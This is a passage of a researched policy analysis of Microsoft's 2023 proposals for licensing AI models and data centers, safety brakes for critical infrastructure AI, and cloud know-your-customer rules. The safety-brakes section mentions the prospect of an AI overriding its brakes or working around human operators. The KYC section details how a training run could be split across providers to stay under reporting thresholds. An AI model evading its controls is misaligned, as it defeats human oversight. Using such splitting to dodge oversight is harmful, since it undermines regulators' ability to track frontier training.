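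To get a license, an operator would have to meet requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly for compliance with export controls. Microsoft did not propose a standard for any of them. A site that can keep out ordinary criminals may not be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service, so the cost of qualifying would depend heavily on which of the two the regulator required it to keep out.

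Once licensed, the operator would have a continuing duty to protect the models at its site from attack and to share information about threats with the developer and the regulator. It would also have to help enforce export controls as they changed, including controls on the models themselves, and be able to apply safety brakes to AI that runs critical infrastructure. For sensitive uses, it might have to check who its customers were, as banks do. This check was part of an approach Microsoft called KY3C, short for "know your cloud, know your customer, know your content."

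Each license would help enforce the other. If a developer without a model license tried to rent enough chips for a frontier training run, a licensed operator would notice the size of the job, ask for the developer's license and perhaps report the request. An unlicensed operator could not lawfully take the job. The developer would also have to make sure that its data center held a license. An illegal project would therefore usually require two companies to break the law, and each would risk any license it held.

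This protection is much weaker when the same company develops the models and operates the data centers, as Google does. Nobody outside the company would then check the size of its training runs. A regulator would have to inspect such a company more closely, or require it to report its use of computing power directly.

Microsoft was also inconsistent about which data centers would need a license. In its chart, the license covers "training and deployment". The heading of the detailed section says "testing or deployment", but the text below it describes sites where companies develop and deploy models. "Testing" may be a mistake for "training", but the same heading appears in two later editions of the paper. Taken literally, the heading would exempt sites that only train models, even though a new model first becomes worth stealing at the site where it is trained.

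Licensing deployment as well as training would extend the plan from perhaps a handful of sites to many more, some of them outside the territory of the government issuing the license. Microsoft explained that running a finished model does not require the highly specialized machines needed to train one, and that companies run models in several countries. It did not explain whether an American regulator would inspect a data center in Sweden before an American model could run there, or accept a Swedish license instead.

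### Safety brakes

Microsoft took the idea of a safety brake from elevators, which many people were afraid to ride in the 1850s. At the New York World's Fair in 1854, Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform and cut the cable, and his new brake caught the platform. Microsoft also cited circuit breakers and emergency brakes on school buses as devices that made people willing to accept a dangerous technology.

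Microsoft's plan has four steps. The government would decide which AI systems need safety brakes, and developers would build the brakes into those systems. Companies that use the systems, such as power companies, would test and monitor them regularly. The systems could run only in licensed data centers, whose operators could also intervene.

The United States officially recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, communications and emergency services. Microsoft did not want to cover all the AI used in them, since a power company's customer service software cannot black out a city. It suggested starting with systems that meet these criteria:

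- They make decisions or take actions that affect large networked systems.
- They process or direct physical inputs and outputs.
- They work autonomously or partly autonomously.
- They pose a significant risk of large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm.

Microsoft's list joins the four criteria with "and", which suggests that a system must meet all of them. On that reading, AI that operates the valves of a city's water supply would need safety brakes. AI that routes payments between banks might not, because it moves nothing physical, even though its failure could do great economic damage. Microsoft offered the criteria only as a starting point for discussion.

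Each system would have to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people would need a way to disengage it if it behaved in unintended ways. Operators would test it where they planned to use it, because a model that is safe in an office may not be safe in a power plant. Microsoft also wanted it to be "provable" that people could stay in control at all times. This is a very high standard, because it would be hard to prove that the person at the switch will notice a problem in time, even if engineers can prove that the switch disconnects the model.

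The elevator is also an easier case than the power grid. An elevator is safe once it stops, but someone has to keep a grid's supply and demand in balance after its AI controller is off. The power company would need staff or simpler software ready to take over, and Microsoft did not describe this handover. The second brake makes the problem harder because the data center's staff can cut off the model but know less than the power company about what will happen next. Microsoft expected the two companies and their regulators to coordinate closely, but it did not settle who would decide in an emergency.

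Microsoft acknowledged that a sufficiently capable AI might override the brakes, or predict what people would do and work around it. In reply, it cited the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and concluded that neither could evade human oversight in this way. Microsoft accepted that such testing would have to continue. Its reply was reasonable for the models of 2023, but brakes matter most for the systems most likely to defeat them, and the reply gives no assurance about later models.

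### What the plan means for open-weight models

Microsoft's proposed licenses would make it very hard to release an open-weight model above the threshold, although Microsoft did not propose banning such models. The developer could deploy a licensed model only for permitted uses, in a licensed data center, and with monitoring after release, but it could not enforce any of these conditions on people who had downloaded the model. A regulator could exempt open-weight models only by giving up most of the conditions Microsoft wanted in the license.

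Microsoft wrote that many experts consider it essential for security to keep the parameters of some models secret, and it called parameters the "crown jewels".

Models below the threshold would not need a license. Microsoft said it did not want to regulate the "rich ecosystem" of existing models, and it described smaller open-source models as important. Open-weight developers would reach a fixed threshold as their models improved, and would then have to stop publishing their best work. If regulators instead raised the threshold each year to keep up with the leading companies, these developers could continue publishing, but models that once seemed dangerous enough to license would become available to everyone.

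The rules on critical infrastructure could affect even a modest open-weight model, because they depend on what a system controls as well as how capable it is. If a water company downloaded a small model and used it to run pumps from a computer in its own building, that computer might count as AI infrastructure that needs a license. Microsoft said such companies could qualify for a license themselves, though a small town's water company might find it easier to rent space from a licensed cloud provider.

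### What Microsoft committed itself to

The paper lists three "Microsoft commitments to an AI licensing regime". Microsoft would share its knowledge of advanced models to help governments set the threshold. It would support governments in defining what a developer must do to get a license. It would also support their efforts to enforce the system, including by licensing data center operators.

The first two commitments required little of Microsoft. Governments needed the help, since few officials in 2023 had worked with frontier models. But a company that helps set the threshold also influences which of its own products fall below it, and Microsoft did not promise to publish its advice or to share any particular information.

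The third commitment could be much more burdensome. As one of the largest data center operators, Microsoft would have to accept inspections, and it could lose a major business if a regulator withdrew its license. However, the commitment is to support government efforts, so it requires nothing of Microsoft until a government makes one. It is hard to see how the company could have clearly broken any of the three commitments except by opposing a licensing bill.

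Microsoft made firmer promises elsewhere in the same paper. It said it would publish an annual report on how it manages AI risks and have experts independent of its product teams try to break its high-risk systems before release. Anyone can check whether the report appears. Microsoft could have made a similar promise about its own data centers, such as telling the government about large training runs there without waiting for a law, but none of its three licensing commitments goes that far.

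### The editions for India, Japan and the UK

Microsoft's 2023 editions of *Governing AI* for India and Japan repeat the licensing proposals and the three commitments almost word for word. One small change makes data center licensing sound less urgent. In May Microsoft wrote that enforcement "will require" going down to the data centers, but in these editions it wrote "will ultimately require".

The two editions also added a proposal for international recognition, under which a system that one country certifies as safe would qualify as safe in others. Microsoft compared this to the common safety standards for aircraft, which let an airline fly from Delhi to New York without refitting the plane midway. Developers would avoid repeating tests in dozens of countries. But if national standards differed, developers could apply wherever approval was easiest and then sell everywhere. Aviation largely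 avoids this problem because countries first agreed on common standards, which did not exist for frontier models.

Microsoft's *Governing AI* for the UK is vaguer about licensing. The British government preferred to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, and Microsoft welcomed that approach. The May paper had called for "new regulations and licensing" for frontier models, preferably under a new agency. The corresponding passage in the UK edition calls only for "new regulations" and omits the agency. The chart still includes both licenses, and AI that controls critical infrastructure would run only in licensed data centers.

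Microsoft wanted the G7 countries to include model licensing in a voluntary code, which each country would then write into its national system. Governments could choose whether to adopt the code, but a company in a country that did could still face a binding license. Microsoft also wanted the code to let developers "attest" that their systems meet international standards. If a developer's own statement were enough, the result would be closer to self-certification than to the license Microsoft proposed in May 2023.

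### The company that built OpenAI's supercomputer

Microsoft used its own work for OpenAI to explain why data centers matter. At a site west of Des Moines, Iowa, it had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips and more than 285,000 processor cores. The supercomputer was one of the five most powerful in the world when it opened in 2020. Brad Smith said in his speech that everyone was talking about GPT-4 without asking where it was made. Engineers in California had designed it, he said, but it "was really made in Iowa".

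Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019. It ran GPT-4 on its Azure cloud service, sold other businesses access to the model, and offered its own AI products, such as Bing Chat. Its plan would have required every frontier developer to use a licensed data center, and Microsoft already rented data center capacity to other companies.

Brad Smith told the audience that Microsoft "fit in at every layer" of the plan, but he said it would be a huge mistake to conclude that the plan was only for big companies. He and the paper gave three reasons. First, an operator would not have to be a large cloud company to qualify. A power company, for instance, could license its own site. Second, a model developer could build its own data center. Third, developers who preferred to rent could choose from several licensed vendors.

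Any developer that met the standards could legally build a data center, but few could afford one on the scale of the Iowa site. Microsoft (2024) acknowledged nine months later that AI data centers were expensive to build and run and that chips were costly and in short supply. Most of this barrier would exist even without licensing. For a company already spending billions of dollars on a training site, better locks and more security staff would add little to the cost.

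The license could reduce competition more in deployment than in training. Running a finished model takes less specialized equipment than training one, so smaller cloud companies have a better chance of competing in deployment. But many security costs are about the same for a small site as for a large one, so a strict standard could push those companies out of hosting frontier models while hardly affecting Microsoft.

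The claim about several vendors is plausible, but not because of the license, which can only exclude vendors that fail to qualify. Microsoft's 2024 list of data center operators included Amazon, Google, Oracle and IBM, four large Chinese companies, and smaller firms such as CoreWeave and OVH. The other large American companies could probably meet any standard that Microsoft could. The Chinese companies might fail on export controls, and the smaller firms' chances would depend on requirements that Microsoft had offered to help write. Developers would therefore have a choice, but perhaps mainly among very large companies, several of which also sell their own AI models.

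That overlap creates a conflict of interest that none of Microsoft's three reasons addresses. A licensed operator would see the size and timing of training runs by the developers at its site, exchange information with them about threats, and sometimes check who was using their models. An operator with its own AI products could use that knowledge to compete against its customers. The regulator could forbid this as a condition of the license, but Microsoft did not propose such a condition.

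### The AI Access Principles of February 2024

Microsoft published 11 "AI Access Principles" at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona on February 26, 2024. In them, it promised not to use non-public information from developers' work on Azure, including the training and use of their models, to compete with those models.

The principles were mainly a response to concerns about competition. Foo reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft announces principles to foster innovation, competition in AI*, that rivals and antitrust regulators were worried about Microsoft's market power, which its work with OpenAI had increased. Brad Smith compared the announcement with the "Windows Principles" Microsoft adopted in 2006, after more than 15 years of disputes over its operating system. He recalled a member of the Federal Trade Commission telling him then that Microsoft could have avoided many of its problems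 by acting ten years sooner.

Several of the principles overlap with the data center license. Microsoft promised to guard its sites against theft and unauthorized access, to monitor and audit them, and to protect the models running there from cyberattacks. Other principles would let customers move their data to another cloud provider and let developers sell their models directly instead of through Microsoft's marketplace. Microsoft also promised to expand its computing capacity for open-source as well as proprietary models, and announced a partnership with Mistral AI, a French open-source developer. It did not discuss how the licenses it proposed in 2023 would affect an open-source developer whose models became powerful enough to need one.

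Microsoft called its AI Access Principles "a self-regulatory initiative" and said it would continue to respect the law and the role of regulators. It did not mention licensing models or data centers in the announcement. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Announces 11 AI Access Principles* described the principles as more aspirational than legally binding. A licensed operator that misused a developer's data could lose the right to host frontier models. If Microsoft did the same under its principles, it would mainly risk its reputation and its customers' trust, unless it had also broken a contract or a competition law. Microsoft could also revise the principles at any time, and said it expected to do so.

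### Brad Smith's position since 2023

Brad Smith was still arguing for licenses in September 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that Microsoft supported a proposed licensing system under an independent oversight body (Smith, 2023). His later statements are harder to reconcile with the original plan.

*Senate Hearing 119-143* lists Brad Smith as a witness alongside Altman in May 2025. Senator Cruz claimed that all four witnesses opposed prior approval, but Smith could have opposed it for AI in general and still supported licensing a few frontier models.

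In 2023 Brad Smith said that the United States would need a new generation of export controls, or at least an evolution of the existing ones, and that licensed data centers should help prevent violations. In July 2025 he warned that new controls could stop American companies from becoming the world's leading exporters of AI services, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). He wanted the government to expand or copy its recent AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates. These positions can be consistent, since a company may want to stop the theft of models and still sell AI services abroad. But export controls had become a threat to Microsoft's sales, and Smith no longer presented them as something its data centers could help enforce.

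At a summit in India in February 2026, Microsoft's president said that AI companies do not need laws to do the right thing (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). He was talking about child safety and the future of work, so the remark does not show that he had changed his mind about frontier models. Still, Microsoft had written in 2023 that the guardrails for AI "should not be left to technology companies alone".

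By July 2026, Microsoft's Brad Smith was complaining about a lack of rules. The Commerce Department had just used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models over a cybersecurity risk. In a Fortune interview, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026), Smith said the government was right to act but had only one legal tool for doing so. He called the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said it made it impossible for businesses to plan. He agreed that frontier models need an assessment before release, and wanted the government to have the tools it needed without being heavy-handed.

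The 2023 model license would have been such a tool. It would have given the government published requirements to apply to Anthropic's models and, if the government could suspend or revoke the license, a direct way to take those models off the market. Nolan does not report that he asked for one.

Smith was more specific in October, when he told the BBC that washing machines and milk face more safety rules than AI. *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) reports that he wanted global regulation, and *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted Britain to lead. *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith* (Mills, 2026) lists three demands: companies would have to report incidents in which AI causes harm, AI systems would have "emergency brakes" to shut them down if they go rogue,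 and government-led evaluators would examine products before release.

The safety brakes clearly come from the 2023 plan, although that plan required them only for AI that controls critical infrastructure. It is unclear from Mills's list whether a developer would have to wait for a favorable evaluation or only submit to the test. If the developer had to wait, the evaluation could be part of a license. Otherwise, the proposal would be closer to OpenAI's June blueprint, in which the government examines a model but cannot stop it. The list does not include a license for data centers.

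*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, November 2026) compares the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and still relies mainly on the May 2023 paper for Microsoft's. It summarizes Microsoft's proposal as licensing models for deployment and data centers for training. Microsoft's own chart, however, extended the data center license to deployment, which would involve most of the sites and most of the smaller operators.

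## Know-your-customer duties for cloud providers

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a company to verify who its customers are, judge how risky they are, and watch for suspicious activity. Banks have had such duties for decades. In May 2023 Microsoft proposed a version for AI as part of its plan for licensed data centers, and researchers worked out a more detailed one later that year. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The providers' trade groups objected to most of it, though one whose members included Microsoft accepted checks aimed at the most capable models.

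### The duty in banking

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, took US banking law as their model. When a company opens an account, the bank's work has four steps:

1. The bank identifies the company and verifies its details. It also finds out who the beneficial owners are, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the company.
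2. It assesses the risk that the customer will misuse the account, and checks riskier customers more closely.
3. It monitors the account for as long as it stays open, looking for activity that does not fit what it knows about the customer.
4. It reports suspicious activity to the government. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury, collects these reports and can investigate.

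Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting and more evasion by customers. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums across several days or accounts, a practice known as structuring. Others hid behind shell companies. Preventing financial crime is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on it in 2022.

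### Microsoft's KY3C

Microsoft's KY3C covered the cloud, the customer and the content, but only the duty to know the customer closely resembles what banks do.

"Know your cloud" is the developer's duty to use a licensed data center. It reverses the know-your-customer duty in banking, because the customer checks the supplier.

"Know your customer" duties would apply in certain cases, such as sensitive uses of a model. Microsoft's blueprint gives two answers about who should check customers. The foreword places the duty on whichever company deals directly with the customer, which could be the model's developer, the maker of an application or the cloud operator. The detailed section places it on the operator of the cloud where the model runs, which is often a different company. If an engineering firm subscribes to a design program built on GPT-4, the program's maker knows the firm, but Microsoft,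 which runs GPT-4 on its cloud, may know only the program's maker.

Microsoft acknowledged that it had not settled who should collect and keep which customer data. The answer affects privacy and how well the checks work. If all three companies collect identity documents, thieves can steal them from any of the three. If only the application maker does, a customer who spreads a dangerous project over several applications will look harmless to each maker, and the cloud operator won't have the names it needs to link the activity to one customer. Microsoft also did not specify how long companies should keep the data or which uses counted as sensitive.

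"Know your content" means labeling AI-generated video, audio and other material, and some original material that AI has altered. Microsoft thought this would require new laws, but it did not specify whether the developer, the application maker or the person publishing the material should have to apply the label. It promised to label images and videos from its own Bing Image Creator and Microsoft Designer. Labeling does not help find unlicensed training runs, though it can help people spot fake videos.

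Microsoft suggested that "substantial uses of compute that are consistent with large training runs" be reported to a regulator, which would investigate further. Data center operators would presumably make the reports, since the passage is about them. Microsoft called this "one possible approach" and did not set a compute threshold.

### A month on 10,000 chips

Suppose a company rents 10,000 AI chips, each able to do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume the company gets 40 percent of that speed:

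10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

After 29 days the company has used 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and about 6.9 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $14 million.

The operator knows a good deal about this job from its billing records, but much of what a regulator would want to know is available only from the customer.

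| Question | What the operator can see | What it must ask the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is it? | The name on the contract and the source of payment | Who ultimately owns the company |
| How much computation? | The type and number of chips and the hours rented | How efficiently the software used them |
| Is it training? | Whether the customer ordered a large, tightly linked cluster | What the chips are actually doing |
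| Is it dangerous? | Very little | The model's purpose, training data and test results |

Even the amount of computation is an estimate. If the customer's software ran at 30 percent of full speed instead of 40, the same rental would produce only 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below the threshold. At 50 percent it would produce 1.25 × 10²⁵. Developers also use rented chips for experiments, and Egan and Heim note that a project's total computation can be two to four times that of the final training run. A customer that has rented 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have used only a quarter of that to train its final model.

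It is harder for cloud providers to establish what a customer is using the chips for. Running a finished model for millions of users can keep as many chips busy as training a new one. The connections a customer requests give a clue, because training needs very fast links between chips. Providers generally promise not to look at customers' data, and some offer "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from looking. A provider can therefore report that a customer rented 10,000 linked chips for 29 days, but it cannot tell whether the resulting model translates novels or designs toxins.

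Egan and Heim proposed that operators set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. In this case, the warnings would come around days 15 and 24. The operator would cut off access for a customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity checks. They expected customers to take operators by surprise only rarely, because chips were scarce and a customer who wanted thousands of them usually had to negotiate with a sales team.

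The customer could instead split the job among four providers, much as people structure cash deposits by dividing them to stay below a bank's reporting threshold. It could rent 2,500 chips from each for the same 29 days, and each provider would record only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. However, training one model across distant sites is difficult because the links between them are much slower than those inside a single cluster. A simpler method would be to rent all 10,000 chips from one provider for about a week, save the partly trained model, and move it to the next. Each provider would again record a quarter of the job.

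Providers could detect a training run split among them by comparing customer lists, but they are competitors, and antitrust law may restrict what they share. Egan and Heim suggest legal guidance or a statutory exemption, and a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. Comparing names would still miss a customer that rented through different shell companies, unless the providers had also identified the owners. Alternatively, all providers could report to one regulator, which would add up the totals. But the regulator would have to set the reporting threshold well below 10²⁵ FLOP to detect the separate parts of the run, and would then receive many more reports about ordinary customers.

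### Two academic designs

Egan and Heim turned the idea into a scheme that could work without a licensing law. Their threshold would start at the computation used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, so that it covered only a handful of projects. Officials would review it regularly and might lower it as algorithms became more efficient, or raise it as society became better at managing the risks. Without changes, the threshold would soon cover more companies, since the computation used to train leading models was doubling every six to 12 months.

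A provider would collect a customer's registration papers, a list of its directors, and its owners' names, nationalities and identification numbers, and check them against government registries. It would ask for a general description of the project and monitor whether later use matched it. It would keep records of the customers it refused as well as those it served.

The provider would report only large customers that matched a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, a place on the US Entity List of companies subject to export restrictions, or a request for far more computation than the leading models needed. A well-known American developer could probably complete the 29-day job without a report, whereas under Microsoft's suggestion the size of the job alone could trigger one. Microsoft's approach would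 give a regulator more information about who was training large models, including ordinary developers, while the Egan and Heim approach would depend more on a well-written profile.

Egan and Heim's scheme would also let officials order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that broke the rules, and would require companies on the Entity List to get an export license to rent computation above the threshold. They considered this more precise than controlling chip exports, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a government cannot recall an exported chip. They wanted substantial penalties for providers that deliberately failed to comply, because banks had done so little before the Boston case, and suggested rewards for whistleblowers.

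Like Microsoft's data center license, the scheme is weakest for companies that train models on their own chips. Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for these companies to keep similar records, but expected the government would need more legal authority to require it.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a longer paper by Heim and other researchers, gives cloud providers a broader role that includes security and record keeping. It divides customer verification into three technical tasks: identity verification, workload classification and compute accounting. In the 29-day example, these mean finding out who the customer is, whether it is training a model, and how much computation it has used. The distinction is useful because a provider can succeed at one task and fail at another. For example, it may know who owns a customer but be unable to tell training from ordinary use, or it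 may recognize a training run but see only a quarter of it.

The paper also considers how to regulate the providers themselves, as Microsoft's proposed data center license would have done. California's S.B. 1047 also included customer checks among its duties for operators of large computing clusters.

### What the 2024 rule would have required

The Department of Commerce (2024) based its proposal on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services, and President Biden signed the second, on AI, in October 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) summarizes the two main duties. Cloud providers would have to run a program to identify foreign customers. They would also have to report transactions with foreigners that could result in a large AI model capable of helping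 with cyberattacks.

The first duty was much broader than anything in KY3C. It covered all "infrastructure as a service", the rental of servers, storage and networks, regardless of how much a customer rented or for how long. The second was close to Microsoft's suggestion about reporting large training runs, but applied only to foreign customers. Neither required a developer to wait for government consent. Commerce had received 522 comments by the April 29 deadline, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024).

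### The objections to checking identities

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and BSA, a trade group for software companies, pointed out that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. CCIA (2024) argued that this made the rule unlawful, because the emergency powers law that Commerce relied on did not authorize the president to regulate transactions with no foreign connection. BSA (2024) expected the checks to be slow and costly and to require staff to read documents in many languages, while foreign competitors had no such duty.

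CCIA also doubted that the checks would work, because hackers could use stolen identities or avoid opening an account by taking over other people's devices, as the Chinese-backed group Volt Typhoon had done. CCIA (2024) and ten other associations made a similar argument in a joint letter, citing a presidential advisory committee's conclusion that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which also signed the letter, went further in its own comment and asked the government to "revise or rescind" the 2021 order.

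Most of these groups preferred abuse deterrence programs, in which providers look for suspicious behavior and respond to it. Commerce had offered to exempt providers with such programs from the identity checks, though not from AI reporting. CCIA complained that Commerce could withdraw the exemption at any time, without notice or appeal, so companies might not risk the investment.

Outside researchers were more favorable. CSET (2024) acknowledged that identity checks would not prevent every misuse but recommended them to Commerce as "an important and appropriate first step".

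The industry's doubts about customer checks apply more to hacking than to AI training. A hacker may need only a few servers for a few hours, and a stolen credit card might be enough to get them. Someone who wants 10,000 chips for a month has to negotiate a contract and pay millions of dollars, so the provider has time and a commercial reason to check who they are. The cost of checking customers is also less of a concern for large training runs. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) describes most of the group's members as small or medium-sized businesses. Many of them would have had to check customers under Commerce's rule, but few would have enough advanced chips to fall under a scheme limited to frontier training.

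### Who should report a training run

BSA wrote that KYC requirements "can play an important role" in overseeing AI if they focus on the most capable models. It wanted Commerce to replace its vague definition of a large AI model with a compute threshold, and suggested 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in Biden's order. The 29-day job would use about a tenth of that. Reaching the threshold would take about 289 days on the same 10,000 chips, or 29 days on 100,000.

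One of BSA's two objections to making cloud providers report was that the proposed reports included facts providers often do not have, such as how a customer trained its model, how well it protected its systems, and whether anyone had gained unauthorized access to the model's parameters. Egan and Heim described similar limits on what an operator knows.

Second, BSA argued that the reports would violate the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars providers from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Those records include names, addresses and means of payment, which are among the facts an operator can see for itself. SIIA (2024), another software trade group, agreed and added that continuously logging foreign customers' internet addresses would be illegal without a court order.

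If they were right, Commerce could not make providers send these reports without a subpoena, court order or warrant, because an agency cannot override a statute. Congress could change the law, so the objection applies more to Commerce's method than to operator reporting in general. Microsoft had asked for new legislation in 2023, but BSA did not ask Congress to change the law.

BSA suggested instead that foreign customers report their own large training runs. The provider would only check that a customer had sent the notice. This would avoid most of the conflict with privacy law, but an evasive customer could send a false notice, and BSA did not specify what a provider should do if a customer sent none. BSA also wanted to let customers use their accounts while the provider verified them. In the 29-day case, a check that took two weeks would finish when the training run was about half done.

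The group's other requests would have made the rule less strict. It asked Commerce to require providers to keep customer records for at most 90 days, instead of two years after an account was last used or closed, and to remove the criminal penalties, which went up to 20 years in prison in the draft. The 11 associations wanted AI reporting limited to customers from "countries of concern". Both they and BSA asked Commerce to split the rule in two so that it could deal with AI separately. Egan and Heim had recommended nearly the opposite, a single tiered system with light checks for all customers and thorough ones for frontier developers.

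### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Microsoft filed its own comment on April 29. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reported that the company wanted to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and have providers collect only the most useful information. Microsoft's position was closer to BSA's than to the Chamber of Commerce's, since it asked to narrow customer checks rather than abolish them.

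Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, was more critical. It argued that the rule would be ineffective and could harm national security by driving customers to foreign providers or to their own, less secure computers (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Unlike Microsoft, Amazon had not proposed a KYC duty for AI, so its criticism did not contradict an earlier proposal.

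CCIA's comment is the closest guide to Google's position, though a trade group's view may not match each member's on every point. CCIA wrote that its members included major cloud providers and cited Google Cloud as an example of their strength in security. Google Cloud had also joined Microsoft in opposing identity checks under the 2021 order, probably when Commerce first asked for comments that year. Both companies argued then that they already had adequate measures against abuse, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse*.

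Microsoft therefore seems to have opposed broad identity checks before KY3C, and its 2024 comment did not reverse that position. In 2023 it had proposed checking customers in sensitive cases and reporting very large training runs, not identifying everyone who rents a server. Microsoft's blueprint is harder to reconcile with BSA's position on who should report those runs. Under the blueprint, data center operators would tell the regulator about them. A year later BSA, with Microsoft among its members, wanted customers to do so instead. BSA's dozens of members may not all have agreed with every line, but its plan would have relieved cloud companies of the most useful duty in Microsoft's original idea.

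### The rule since 2024

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Akin Gump had expected Commerce to issue a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks are based on an order Trump issued in 2021.

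Cloud companies have since had little reason to argue about the details. When Brad Smith called for AI safety laws in October 2026, customer checks were not among his three demands.

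## What the companies did when binding rules were drafted, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, lawmakers drafted three texts that can be compared with the companies' proposals: a Senate outline for a licensing agency, the European Union's AI Act, and California's S.B. 1047. Only the Senate outline included a license. The other two imposed duties on developers without requiring prior government approval. A company that had asked for a license could reasonably oppose either of these because it was badly written or came from the wrong government, but could not easily call it too strict, since a license is stricter.

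### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that had questioned Altman in May 2023. They announced their outline for an AI law on September 8, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

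The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), reproduced by AGORA, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff were meant to prevent regulatory capture.

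The senators used "register" and "license" for the same scheme and did not specify when the body could refuse an applicant. They still went further than the companies had. Their scheme would have covered GPT-4, which Altman's license would not, and facial recognition, for which neither Altman nor Microsoft had requested a license. The senators also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm, without Section 230 shielding the companies, and they considered letting state attorneys general enforce the rules. They did not mention data centers.

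Brad Smith testified on the outline four days later. In his written statement, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), he called it "a strong and positive step" and wrote that the risks of frontier models were too important to leave to self-regulation alone. He did not object to the mention of GPT-4, on which Microsoft had built several products, and agreed that Congress should replace Section 230 with rules better suited to AI.

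Most of what Smith wanted to change would have added to the framework:

- Data center operators would need a license too, as Microsoft had proposed in May.
- The law would require Microsoft's version of safety brakes. The senators had used the same term for something milder, such as telling people when AI makes a decision about them and giving them a right to human review.
- Companies bidding for federal contracts would attest that they follow standards based on the government's existing framework for AI risk, starting with systems that affect people's rights or access to services.
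- The government would make more use of AI in its own services.

He also warned that Congress needed to consider how a license would affect open-source models.

Smith explained what the license would cover more clearly at the hearing than Microsoft had in its May paper. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), the official record, shows Senator Jon Ossoff asking whether a company would need a license to train a model, sell access to it or use it. Smith answered that it should "mostly" be a license to deploy. A developer might have to notify an authority of its training runs, as Microsoft had already suggested. The authority would then certify the model as safe before release, as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a Boeing plane before an airline can fly it. Smith compared the license to a gate that a developer must pass before offering a model or application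 to anyone.

Ossoff also asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models of the moment or every model above a fixed level. Smith said people were still working on that. He gave the hypothetical example of a university researcher who uses far fewer chips than GPT-4 needed to build an open-source model that does only four things well, one of which is helping someone create a virus. He said such a model would also need controls, but a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could obtain one. The only solution he offered was to build safeguards into the data centers where open-source models run, which would not help if users ran the model at home.

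William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing, but he thought governments could effectively regulate only the use of models. He said people who could not create models in the United States would create them somewhere else.

Another exchange showed how little a company gives up by supporting a license that does not exist. Hawley asked Smith to commit on the spot to raising the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was 13. Smith declined, saying that an eighth grader might use such a tool to learn algebra. Hawley objected that Smith was asking parents to trust Microsoft. When Smith replied that he was not asking for trust and said, "That's why you have a licensing obligation," Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

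Microsoft acted in line with its offer here, and Smith also asked for a further license that would have applied to Microsoft's own data centers. But the outline had no compute threshold, security standard or penalties for Microsoft to object to, and Congress never turned it into a licensing law.

### What OpenAI asked of the EU

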